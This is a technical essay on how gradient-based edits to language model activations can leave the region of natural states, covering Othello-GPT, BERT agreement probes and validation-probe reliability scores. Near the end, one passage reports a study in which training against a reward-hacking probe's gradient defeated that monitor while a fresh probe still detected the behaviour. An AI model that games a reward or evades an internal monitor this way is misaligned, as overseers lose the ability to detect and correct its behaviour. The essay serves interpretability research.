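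Success on unreachable boards may also depend on the rules of the game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) used exhaustive searches to determine which edited boards some game could reach. In standard Othello, every editing method it tested worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. In the adjacent-flip variant, a method called IM did better on reachable boards. In two variants where discs never flip, recoloring a single disc always produces an unreachable board, so every failed single-disc edit there had an unreachable target. Recoloring one black and one white disc together preserves the number of discs of each color, but when the resulting board was unreachable, IM moved the two squares toward their new colors and damaged the rest of the prediction. If discs never flip, their colors follow from the order of play, and training may not lead a model to learn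 a representation in which one color can change independently.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly after all, with each disc belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than being black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for probes that predicted colors. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for the new value to the state at every layer. This is close to a probe-gradient edit, because the gradient of a linear probe's score for a value is its direction for that value.

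The edits by Nanda and colleagues left an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient edits of Li and colleagues and 2.72 without an edit. Two quite different procedures led to nearly the same predictions, which suggests that the effect on legal moves is determinate in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs, with an average error of 0.02. Since every move adds a disc, a board with one disc erased has one too few for the number of moves the model has read, so no game of that length could produce it.

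They also found that, late in a game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which a probe could read the whole board correctly. Edits to the board still worked in 1,000 such positions, with an average error of 0.112. These edits show that the model can use the edited board late in the game, but it may not have needed the full board for its original prediction.

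### Three standards of validity

These cases suggest three standards for an edited state, from strict to loose:

- Exact match: some input produces exactly this state.
- Typical location: the state lies where natural states are dense.
- Same treatment: the later layers treat the state as they treat natural states with the intended value.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered states fail the exact-match standard with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial weights. They define steering as adding a fixed vector to the states of all tokens.

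Their proof extends a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), who showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token states. The squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of falling in the measure-zero set, and a finite number of training steps does not move them into it.

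Mishra and colleagues apply this reasoning to

g = ‖r' − (r + v)‖²

where r is the state before the steering vector v is added at that position, and r' is a state that another prompt produces naturally. The function g is zero only if steering leads exactly to r'. They prove that this almost surely does not happen if v is random, or if it is the difference between the average states of two sets of prompts. If someone chooses v deliberately to reach r', the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

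The theorem assumes a model that reads text from left to right, smooth activation functions such as GELU, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and finitely many steps of gradient descent. For the difference of averages, each set must contain at least two prompts, with some variety in their lengths and tokens. The theorem does not cover quantization (storing numbers at low precision), although experiments with a 4-bit model gave similar results.

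The theorem also doesn't directly cover probe-gradient edits, which depend on the state and the probe, but a similar argument works for FGSM. For a given ε, FGSM can shift a state in only finitely many ways, because each coordinate moves by −ε, 0 or +ε. For each shift, the set of weights for which it leads exactly to another prompt's state has measure zero, and so does the union of these finitely many sets.

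Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using two kinds of steering vector and ten prompts for each. They tried to recover prompts from states with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that tries tokens at each position in turn until one produces the observed state. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural states but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When Mishra and colleagues instead chose the closest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model then behaved as it did without steering.

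SipIt only covers prompts whose tokens keep their original positions, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behavior before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, one model often behaved as if steered. But its states were further from the steered states than with no examples, so similar behavior can evidently arise from quite different states.

Exact match is nevertheless too strict a standard for judging edits. All possible prompts can be numbered one by one, so the states they produce form a countable set within a continuous space. Even a random shift of one billionth would almost surely produce a state that matches none of them. The theorem applies equally to such a shift and to an edit that makes the state unrecognizable.

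The result also depends on whether inputs must be text or can be any vectors. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network block that normalizes its input first, as GPT-2's blocks do, can produce any output vector if its input can be any vector. For such a model, the exact-match standard doesn't separate good edits from bad ones under either definition, because practically every edit fails if inputs must be text, and every edit to a block's output passes if they can be any vectors.

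How close an edited state is to natural ones matters more, but Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work. Natural states can be very close together. Among 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between last-token states in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. An edited state this close to suitable natural states is natural for most practical purposes.

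The typical-location standard allows for this, but the experimenter has to choose the right natural states for the comparison. Editing the state for the sentence about the boy could place it among states from sentences about dogs in a park. The result would look natural and have a plural subject but be the wrong counterfactual. The edited state should be close, by one of several distance measures, to natural states that have the intended value and are otherwise similar to the original.

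Some evidence suggests that an edited state's location affects the model's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of moving a model's state. Moving it along the curved region where natural states lie gave outputs similar to the model's outputs without intervention, while moving it in a straight line gave outputs far from them. Neither method follows a probe's gradient, but the result is a reason for concern about ordinary gradient attacks because nothing constrains them to follow the curve.

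A state can lie outside the usual region without affecting the later layers. Grant and colleagues describe such harmless changes with what they call the behavioral null-space. If ψ is the computation from the edited layer onward and X is a set of states, the behavioral null-space consists of all vectors v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Adding any of these vectors leaves the output unchanged, however far it moves the state. A change can also be harmless if the later layers depend only on the sign of some number in the state, so that 15 has the same effect as 1. This definition depends only on the shift and the later layers, so it applies to any edit, including a probe-gradient one. Grant and colleagues caution that the output can stay the same even if the computation in between changes. Whether a departure from natural states matters therefore depends on whether the experimenter's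 claim is about the model's final output or a particular layer.

Same treatment is the standard that matters most for the claim that BERT uses a subject's number to choose a verb. A typical location makes it more reasonable to assume that an edited state meets this standard, because training adjusted the later layers to work on natural states. The experimenter can test the assumption more directly by comparing how the later layers respond to the edited state with how they respond to natural states from sentences with plural subjects.

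Such a comparison is impossible if no natural state has the intended value. Li and colleagues could still check whether the output was correct for unreachable Othello boards, because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal on them. But English has no rule for which verb form goes with a noun that has no grammatical number, so the output can't be checked in that case.

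## Why following a probe's gradient leads away from natural states

A probe's training examples determine what it predicts for natural states. Its gradient also depends on what it predicts for nearby states that the model never produces, and no training example constrains those predictions.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is 0 in every natural state. A probe with the score h₁ and a probe with the score h₁ + 100h₂ agree on every natural state, so no test on real sentences can distinguish them. The shortest edit that raises the first probe's score by 2 is (2, 0), which keeps h₂ at 0. For the second probe, the shortest such edit is about (0.0002, 0.02), which is almost entirely in a direction in which natural states never vary.

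*How to track your tangent space* (2026) proves a similar result for language models. It analyzes the J-lens, a tool that uses a model's derivatives to interpret its internal states. Under certain conditions, changing the model's behavior off the natural manifold can change the J-lens's readings without changing the model's normal output. Yet in experiments, restricting the J-lens to directions along the manifold made it work substantially worse. Off-manifold derivatives can therefore carry useful information, even though the model's behavior on natural states doesn't determine them. These results concern the model's derivatives rather than a probe's, but a probe's predictions for natural states likewise don't determine its gradient.

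### A worked example in two dimensions

Even a perfectly trained probe can have a misleading gradient. Suppose the states for singular subjects average (0, 0) and those for plural subjects average (2, 0.2). Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so the class means differ by two standard deviations on each coordinate. A probe can classify 84 percent of states correctly using either coordinate alone, and 92 percent using both.

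For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ and a mean difference δ, the optimal linear probe has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20)

The probe's score, 2h₁ + 20h₂, is 0 at the singular mean and 8 at the plural mean. The second weight is ten times the first because a change of 0.1 in h₂ is as informative as a change of 1 in h₁.

The shortest edit that takes the singular mean to a score of 8 follows the gradient, which for a linear probe is the weight vector:

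e = (8/‖w‖²) w = (8/404) × (2, 20) ≈ (0.04, 0.40)

This edit is 0.40 long, a fifth of the distance between the class means (2.01), and lies almost entirely along the second axis. FGSM, which moves every coordinate by the same amount, needs a step of 8/22, or 0.36, on each axis.

We can judge where these edits end by their Mahalanobis distance from a class mean, which is calculated after dividing the deviation on each axis by the standard deviation on that axis. The shortest edit ends −1.96 and +1.96 standard deviations from the plural mean on the two axes, so its distance is √(1.96² + 1.96²), or about 2.8.

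| State | Position | Probe score | Distance from singular mean | Distance from plural mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular mean | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Plural mean | (2, 0.2) | 8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| After the shortest edit | (0.04, 0.40) | 8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| After the FGSM edit | (0.36, 0.36) | 8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The shortest edit gives the state the same probe score as an average plural state but moves it barely closer to the plural mean. Only about 2 percent of natural plural states are as far from the plural mean as the edited state is, and 0.04 percent of natural singular states are as far from the singular mean. The edited state is therefore unusual for either class, though not impossible.

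Whether this matters depends on how the later layers use the state. Suppose they produce a plural verb when h₁ is greater than 1. This rule would give the correct verb for most natural states, but the shortest edit raises h₁ only to 0.04 and FGSM only to 0.36, so the verb would stay singular. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the subject's number.

If the later layers instead respond in proportion to h₂, the shortest edit changes the output twice as much as it should, because it raises h₂ by 0.40 while the natural difference between the classes is 0.20. The FGSM edit changes the output 1.8 times as much as it should.

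The later layers could also weight the two numbers exactly as the probe does. The shortfall on the first axis and the excess on the second would then cancel out, and the output would change by the right amount. So a correct effect on the output doesn't show that the edited state is a typical plural state.

### Why small edits favor directions with little variation

The same pattern appears in any number of dimensions. For any covariance matrix, one can choose axes along which the states vary independently, known as principal directions. If the variance along axis i is λᵢ and the class means differ by δᵢ, the optimal weight is

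wᵢ = δᵢ/λᵢ

If two axes have the same mean difference but one has 100 times the variance of the other, the lower-variance axis therefore gets 100 times the weight, and an edit along the gradient moves the state 100 times as far along it.

The distortion can be much larger in more than two dimensions. Suppose the state has ten axes like the first one in the example and one like the second. The plural mean has a score of 44, and the shortest edit that reaches that score moves the state by 0.2 along each of the ten axes and by 2.0 along the eleventh. The state ends 18 standard deviations beyond the plural mean on the eleventh axis.

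The result depends on measuring the edit's size in the model's raw coordinates. Among edits that reach the same score, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis length is proportional to Σw, which equals δ, the natural difference between the classes. In the worked example, Σw is (1 × 2, 0.01 × 20) = (2, 0.2).

Neuroscientists have encountered this problem when interpreting classifiers of brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use "filter" for a classifier's weights and "pattern" for the direction in which the data change. They prove that multiplying the weights by the data's covariance matrix recovers the pattern, up to a scaling factor.

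In an example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ by 3 in the first of two measurement channels and not at all in the second. The noise in the channels is correlated, so the optimal classifier uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first, and gives the second twice the weight. If this classifier were a probe, the shortest edit that gives one class mean the other's score would be (0.6, 1.2). This edit would change the first channel by only a fifth of the natural difference and move the second by three standard deviations, although the second should not change. Haufe and colleagues note that nonlinear models pose the same difficulties of interpretation.

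Probes of language models show a similar gap between filter and pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 linear probes on states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, across 25 tasks and three layers of each model. They inserted each state from the models' step-by-step reasoning into a run that asked for an immediate answer. The probes predicted from a state whether inserting it would produce the correct answer.

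The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the class means, with a median cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The median cosine between the probe's weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, close to the 0.20 in the worked example. These cosines imply that the shortest edit that moves one class's mean score to the other's would typically be about 30 percent as long as the difference between the class means for LLaMA, and 23 percent for Qwen. The edit would cover only about 9 percent of that difference for LLaMA and 5 percent for Qwen, and the rest of the movement would be perpendicular to it.

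The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, while for the patterns it was 0.99. Two equally careful experimenters could therefore edit the same state in different directions. These figures do not measure how either model would respond to an edit along the weights.

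*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains why probes trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) find directions that are unreliable for interventions. It analyzes probes fitted by ordinary least squares to Llama-2-7B's states on prompts about names and years. The weight of such a probe along a principal direction is the covariance between the state's coordinate in that direction and the target, divided by the coordinate's variance. A direction weakly related to the target can therefore get a large weight if the states hardly vary along it.

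The formula w = Σ⁻¹δ requires enough examples to estimate the covariance matrix. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A probe may then separate the training examples perfectly, as logistic regression did for all 148 concepts tested in *Probing the Probes* (2025). Without regularization, the weights of such a probe grow without limit during training, and their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. This direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary rather than on the overall covariance, so the formula doesn't predict it. It also need not match the difference between the class means.

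### Directions in which the training data do not vary

Directions with little variation attract large weights because they are informative. A neural network can also have a large gradient in directions in which its training data do not vary at all, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has d inputs and m hidden neurons:

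N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

The training data lie in a linear subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ dimensions perpendicular to the data. The entries of each wᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is randomly either 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, while gradient descent trains the wᵢ to classify the data. For any point x₀ in P at which k neurons are active, meaning that wᵢ · x₀ is not negative, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to P satisfies

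‖∇⊥N(x₀)‖ ≥ √(kℓ/(2md))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights.

The proof uses the fact that each gradient descent update to wᵢ is a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in P. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value. The network's gradient at x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, so its perpendicular part is a sum of k random vectors. The squared length of that sum is about kℓ/(md), and the theorem guarantees at least half of this.

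With 768 inputs, half the dimensions perpendicular to the data, and half the neurons active, the bound is 0.35. If the gradient stayed constant, moving 2.8 units perpendicular to the data would be enough to change the network's score by 1. An FGSM edit that changes each of the 768 coordinates by 0.1 has the same length.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that a longer move will change the predicted class, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perpendicular move can flip the prediction. A single direction, generally different from the gradient's, works for every point in P, although the required distance depends on the point. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so for 768-dimensional states it covers only networks with at most three hidden neurons.

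Several differences separate these theorems from probes of a transformer (the type of network that includes BERT and GPT-2):

- **The data.** The theorems require some directions to have exactly zero variance. BERT's layer normalization imposes one exact linear constraint on a layer's states, because it subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them. With only one perpendicular dimension, however, the theorem guarantees its bound with a probability of just 6 percent.
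- **The probe.** The theorems cover a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. The probes of Davies and colleagues have two hidden layers. A linear probe whose weights start at zero has no random weights to keep, and without variation in the data it never acquires any weight in the perpendicular directions.
- **The manifold.** Natural states may lie near a curved surface, for which Melamed and colleagues leave the question open.

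The mechanism may still matter when the variance is small but not zero. Gradient descent changes weights slowly along such directions, so a probe whose training stops early can retain much of its random initialization along them. Its gradient would then combine information about the property with what remains of that initialization.

Melamed and colleagues suggest starting from smaller weights or adding an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. After T steps with learning rate η and penalty λ, the perpendicular weights shrink to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of their starting size. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.01, they would still be at 90 percent after 10,000 steps, so a weak penalty may do little in a typical training run.

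Experiments tested three-layer networks, including one trained on images of handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights made it harder to change a network's prediction by moving the input away from the data subspace, but had almost no effect when the input moved within it. This suggests that the mechanism extends beyond the network in the theorems, though none of these networks was a probe.

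### On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers has directly measured where gradient attacks lead. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) used attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For synthetic letters, the program that generated the images defined the manifold exactly. For real handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbors.

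For both datasets, an attacked image's distance from the manifold nearly equalled the size of the change. The closest natural image to an attacked letter was almost always the original, so the attacks had moved the images nearly perpendicular to the manifold. However, for the synthetic letters, Stutz and colleagues searched only among images of the same letter in the same font. The result therefore shows that the attacks did not resemble shifting, rotating or resizing the letter, but it does not rule out movement toward a different letter.

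They also produced adversarial examples on the manifold by changing a generator's inputs instead of an image's pixels, so the result still looked like a character. An example counted only if the classifier got it wrong while the image's true class stayed the same. These examples were significantly harder to find than unrestricted ones. More training data made them rarer, as it does ordinary classification errors, but it made little difference to unrestricted attacks unless the training included attacked images.

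Under this distinction, an edit toward "plural" can fail in two ways. It can produce a natural-looking state that represents a singular subject but that the probe classifies as plural. Better training data for the probe should make this less common. The edit can also produce a state far from any that a sentence produces, and adding natural examples to the training data may not prevent this. A successful edit would reach a natural state that represents a plural subject. Stutz and colleagues exclude the corresponding outcome from their adversarial examples, because an image whose true class has changed is no longer misclassified.

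Changing a probe's output often takes a smaller edit if the edit can leave the manifold of natural states, because few directions lie along the manifold. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) shows that moving within a subspace brings a point closer to a classifier's boundary only if the gradient has a component in that subspace. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. If natural states varied in only 50 of 768 dimensions, and the gradient were unrelated to them, this fraction would be about 0.26. An edit confined to those dimensions would then have to be about four times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect, so a tight limit on the size of edits could exclude the natural ones.

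### When gradients follow the data

Some classifiers have gradients that lie along the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that this happens exactly when a classifier is much less sensitive to small random changes off the manifold than to small random changes overall. A small change u alters the output by about ∇f · u. Averaged over random changes perpendicular to the manifold, the squared effect is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. A classifier is therefore insensitive to these changes exactly when that part is small.

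Ordinary training did not produce this property in the experiments with image classifiers. With little or no regularization, the classifiers were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Training with added noise or a penalty on the gradient reduced the off-manifold sensitivity first. Stronger regularization also reduced the sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy fell sharply.

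Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible, lies along the manifold. This is consistent with the worked example, where the probe is optimal and its gradient points almost entirely along the axis with little variation. In the theorem, the manifold is a surface with no thickness, so any direction in which natural states vary, even slightly, lies along it. Both axes in the example therefore lie along the manifold, and the theorem does not rule out moving too far along the one with little variation.

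They also argue that a linear model gives no weight to a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label. This holds only if the coordinate is also uncorrelated with the informative coordinates. In a two-channel counterexample by Haufe and colleagues, the classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

One possible remedy is to train the probe on noisy states. For a linear probe fitted by least squares, adding random noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate has the same effect as an L2 penalty of s², and makes the weights proportional to (Σ + s²I)⁻¹δ. The table applies this formula to the worked example. Each edit is the shortest change to the singular mean that gives it the same probe score as the plural mean.

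| Noise (standard deviation) | Ratio of weights | Accuracy on natural states | Cosine between weights and δ | Edited state | Distance from plural mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 10 | 92% | 0.20 | (0.04, 0.40) | 2.8 |
| 0.32 | 1 : 1 | 86% | 0.77 | (1.10, 1.10) | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1 : 0.20 | 85% | 0.995 | (1.96, 0.39) | 1.9 |
| 3.2 | 1 : 0.11 | 84% | above 0.999 | (2.00, 0.22) | 0.2 |

Moderate noise aligns the gradient much better with the difference between the classes but produces a far worse edit. The probe relies less on the second number, so the state has to move further to reach the target score, and half of that movement is still along the thin axis. Only strong noise brings the edited state close to the plural mean, and it lowers the probe's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Neither a probe's accuracy nor its gradient's direction is therefore enough to predict where an edit will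 end.

### Whether the edits are adversarial attacks

Tucker and colleagues defended their edits as a guided search among valid readings of ambiguous sentences, not an attack. They also argued that attacks on images are meant to fool a classifier with changes people cannot see, whereas they searched for edits that change the outputs of both the probe and the language model.

The ambiguity makes the target reading legitimate, but the search follows only the probe's loss, so it may not find a state that represents that reading. In the worked example, the plural mean is a valid target, but the edit reaches the right score while ending 2.8 standard units away from it.

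Agreement between the probe and the model is stronger evidence. Tucker and colleagues tested BERT on 243 sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", in which either "was" or "were" fits. They edited the states toward each reading, using a three-layer probe trained separately for each layer of BERT. At layers 4 to 21, plural verbs were more likely after edits toward the plural reading than after edits toward the singular reading. General damage to the states would not explain why the effects differed in the expected direction.

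Random weights left over from the probes' initialization probably don't explain this result either. In a linear probe, such weights could point toward plural verbs by chance. Because a linear probe's gradient is the same for every state, that direction could then work for all 243 sentences, and an edit in the opposite direction would favor singular verbs. Testing more sentences would not reveal the coincidence, but separately trained probes at 18 layers gave similar results, which makes it unlikely.

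An edit that changes both the probe's output and the model's can still be adversarial, because both may be responding to the same unnatural change. The probe and the model learned from the same kind of natural states. If the later layers need the subject's number and read it as accurately as possible, they may weight the state's directions much as the probe does, including those with little variation. An edit can then exploit the same sensitivity in both. Similarly, adversarial images that target one classifier often fool another. Stutz and colleagues repeated their experiments with such transferred attacks and obtained similar results.

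Even so, if the model responds to a direction that carries information about syntax in natural states, it probably uses some of that information. The size of the response is less reliable, because the edit may move the state much further in that direction than any change in the sentence's interpretation would. The response may also come from a pathway that natural states don't activate.

Optimizing against a probe can make that probe unreliable while the information it detected remains in the model's internal states. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a probe for reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as part of the training signal. When training also followed the gradient of the probe's score through those states, the original probe became much worse at detecting reward hacking, but a newly trained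 linear probe could still detect it. This training changed the model's weights over many steps, whereas a probe-gradient edit changes only a state.

An unchanged output is also ambiguous. Tucker and colleagues found only small and inconsistent effects in the BERT model fine-tuned for answering questions, and the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of reading. They suggested that this model may not use syntax but acknowledged that they could not prove it. The worked example suggests that the later layers might instead use syntax from directions with a lot of natural variation, along which a probe's gradient hardly moves the state. Fine-tuning could have changed which directions those layers use while leaving syntax just as easy for a probe to detect.

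## Checking that the edit changed the target property and nothing else

A gradient attack is optimized to make its probe predict the target value, so that probe's prediction is no evidence that the edit worked. Canby and colleagues therefore judge edits with other classifiers, called validation probes, that are not used to make the edits. One validation probe predicts the property that the edit should change, and another predicts a property that it should leave alone.

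In the test sentences, such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the target property is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"). The non-target property is the number of a noun directly before the gap that belongs to a prepositional phrase ("keys"), which should not influence the verb. Only about 17 percent of the test sentences contain such a noun.

Canby and colleagues used separate sets of sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, train the validation probes, and test the edits. In ordinary text, the grammatical number of the subject is correlated with that of the second noun. In test sentences with both nouns, the second noun is singular about 86 percent of the time when the subject is singular and 71 percent of the time when the subject is plural. Canby and colleagues chose the validation probes' training sentences so that the two properties were independent. They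 left the correlation in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, because experimenters often cannot remove it in practice.

### Probes that rely on correlated properties

The correlation matters because a probe for one property may partly rely on another. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when using the second property doesn't make the probe more accurate. The theorem concerns a linear probe that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. Even when the features that encode the target property are enough to classify every training example correctly, the probe will give weight to other features if these also separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary.

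In a small example, the first coordinate of a state encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the second encodes the same for the other noun. Positive values mean plural. The training data contain four kinds of state.

| Subject | Other noun | State |
|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | (1, 1) |
| plural | singular | (3, −1) |
| singular | singular | (−1, −1) |
| singular | plural | (−3, 1) |

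A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four points correctly, but its boundary passes within 1 unit of two of them. A probe that adds the two numbers is equally accurate, and its boundary is 1.41 units from all four points, so training for the widest margin selects the second probe.

The sentence about the boy and the keys corresponds to (−3, 1), which sums to −2. The shortest edit that raises the sum to +2 changes the pair to (−1, 3). The probe now classifies the subject as plural, although the first number is still negative. Half of the change that the experimenter attributes to "boy" is an exaggeration of the plural in "keys".

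A validation probe trained on the same kind of data would make the same error. If its training data also include cases in which the nouns differ in number, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the widest-margin probe uses only the first coordinate and would correctly classify the subject as still singular.

Kumar and colleagues also applied INLP, which removes the directions of one linear classifier after another, to models that did not use the target property. A correct removal would therefore have left the models' accuracy unchanged. One model judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in INLP's training data, the model's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. An experimenter who took these drops as evidence would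 wrongly conclude that the models had used the property.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the model had to detect number words, and the property to remove was sentence length. INLP made the model depend on sentence length, which it had previously ignored. At one level of correlation, changing a sentence's length shifted the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy started to drop.

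Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. Part of this follows directly for gradient-based interventions, since an attack on a slanted linear probe moves the state in the slanted direction, as in the example. The collapse to chance does not apply to them, because it comes from removing one direction after another. To address such doubts, Canby and colleagues let the correlation affect the edits, keep it out of the validation probes, and measure the resulting damage.

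Kumar and colleagues recommend another check that would work equally well for gradient edits. The experimenter trains a model that demonstrably does not use a property, then applies the intervention on that property to the model. If the output changes, the intervention has altered something besides the property.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. The scores compare such sets of probabilities by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

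TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no value in common. Khorasani and colleagues, who apply the same test to other models, write completeness as

C = 1 − TV(p_after, p_target)

Here p_after is the probability distribution that the validation probe for the target property outputs after the edit, and p_target assigns a probability of 1 to the intended value. If the probe assigns a 90 percent probability to "plural" after an edit toward plural, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. For edits of this kind, completeness equals the probability that the probe assigns to the intended value.

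For methods that erase a property, Canby and colleagues use a different target, in which every value is equally probable. They reason that a model without information about number should not favor either value.

Selectivity compares the report on the non-target property before and after the edit:

S = 1 − TV(p_after, p_before) / (1 − min p_before)

The denominator is the largest possible distance, which occurs when all the probability moves to the value that was least likely before the edit. Suppose the validation probe gives "keys" a 90 percent probability of being plural before the edit and 60 percent afterward. The distance is 0.3, the largest possible distance is 0.9, and selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67.

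Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

In BERT's final layer, FGSM reached a completeness of 0.8923 and a selectivity of 0.3994. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.552 here. The ordinary average would be 0.646, and the gap between the two means grows as the scores become more unequal. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its ordinary average would be about 0.5, while its reliability would be close to 0.

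### Results in BERT's final layer

Canby and colleagues compared three linear methods with three gradient attacks on nonlinear probes: FGSM (one step), PGD (40 smaller steps) and AutoAttack (a combination of attacks).

INLP and RLACE erase the property. INLP deletes a state's component along the direction of each INLP classifier. RLACE searches for a set of directions whose removal makes even the best linear classifier as inaccurate as possible. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves each component to the side of the intended value, with a parameter α controlling how far. If a singular state has a component of −3 along a direction of length 1, INLP changes that component to 0, while AlterRep changes it to 3α.

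The following scores come from the preprint of February 2025. Each method has the setting that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient attack | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | gradient attack | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack | gradient attack | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| AlterRep | linear, sets a new value | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
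| INLP | linear, erases | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | linear, erases | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

As measured by the validation probe, the gradient attacks usually changed the subject's number, but they also changed much else. A selectivity of 0.40 means that the probe's output for the other noun shifted by 60 percent of the largest possible amount. Part of this shift probably comes from the correlation between the two nouns, which the attacked probes could use.

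These are best-case figures, taken from the most successful of the 29 edit sizes between 0.005 and 5 that Canby and colleagues tried. All three attacks did best at ε = 0.112. Davies, Jiang and Zhai had chosen a close value, 0.1, by trial, so their experiment on lexical relations may have caused similar collateral damage.

PGD's completeness was lower than FGSM's at the same size, although PGD normally does better against the probe it attacks. This is probably because its extra steps exploit peculiarities of that probe that the validation probe does not share. An experimenter who checked only the attacked probe would probably have preferred PGD.

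INLP's best setting here removed only 8 of 768 dimensions, while the worst damage in Kumar and colleagues' experiments came after many more rounds of removal. This difference may explain why INLP's high selectivity here seems to conflict with the damage they found. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer have since proposed replacing INLP with other erasure methods, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025).

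### Other layers and other models

AlterRep had an advantage only in layers 10 to 12 of BERT. In the preprint, the gradient attacks were the most reliable methods in all earlier layers, and FGSM and PGD in layer 4 had the highest reliability of any method in any layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes number nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output. They expect a more flexible edit to cause unnecessary damage where a linear one is enough.

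The published version of December 2025 extends the test to GPT-2 and three models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. It concludes that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions", though BERT's last layers remain an exception. The preprint's abstract recommended linear methods for later layers in general and called erasure methods far less reliable than the others. The published abstract makes neither claim. The advantage of linear methods in later layers may therefore be specific to BERT.

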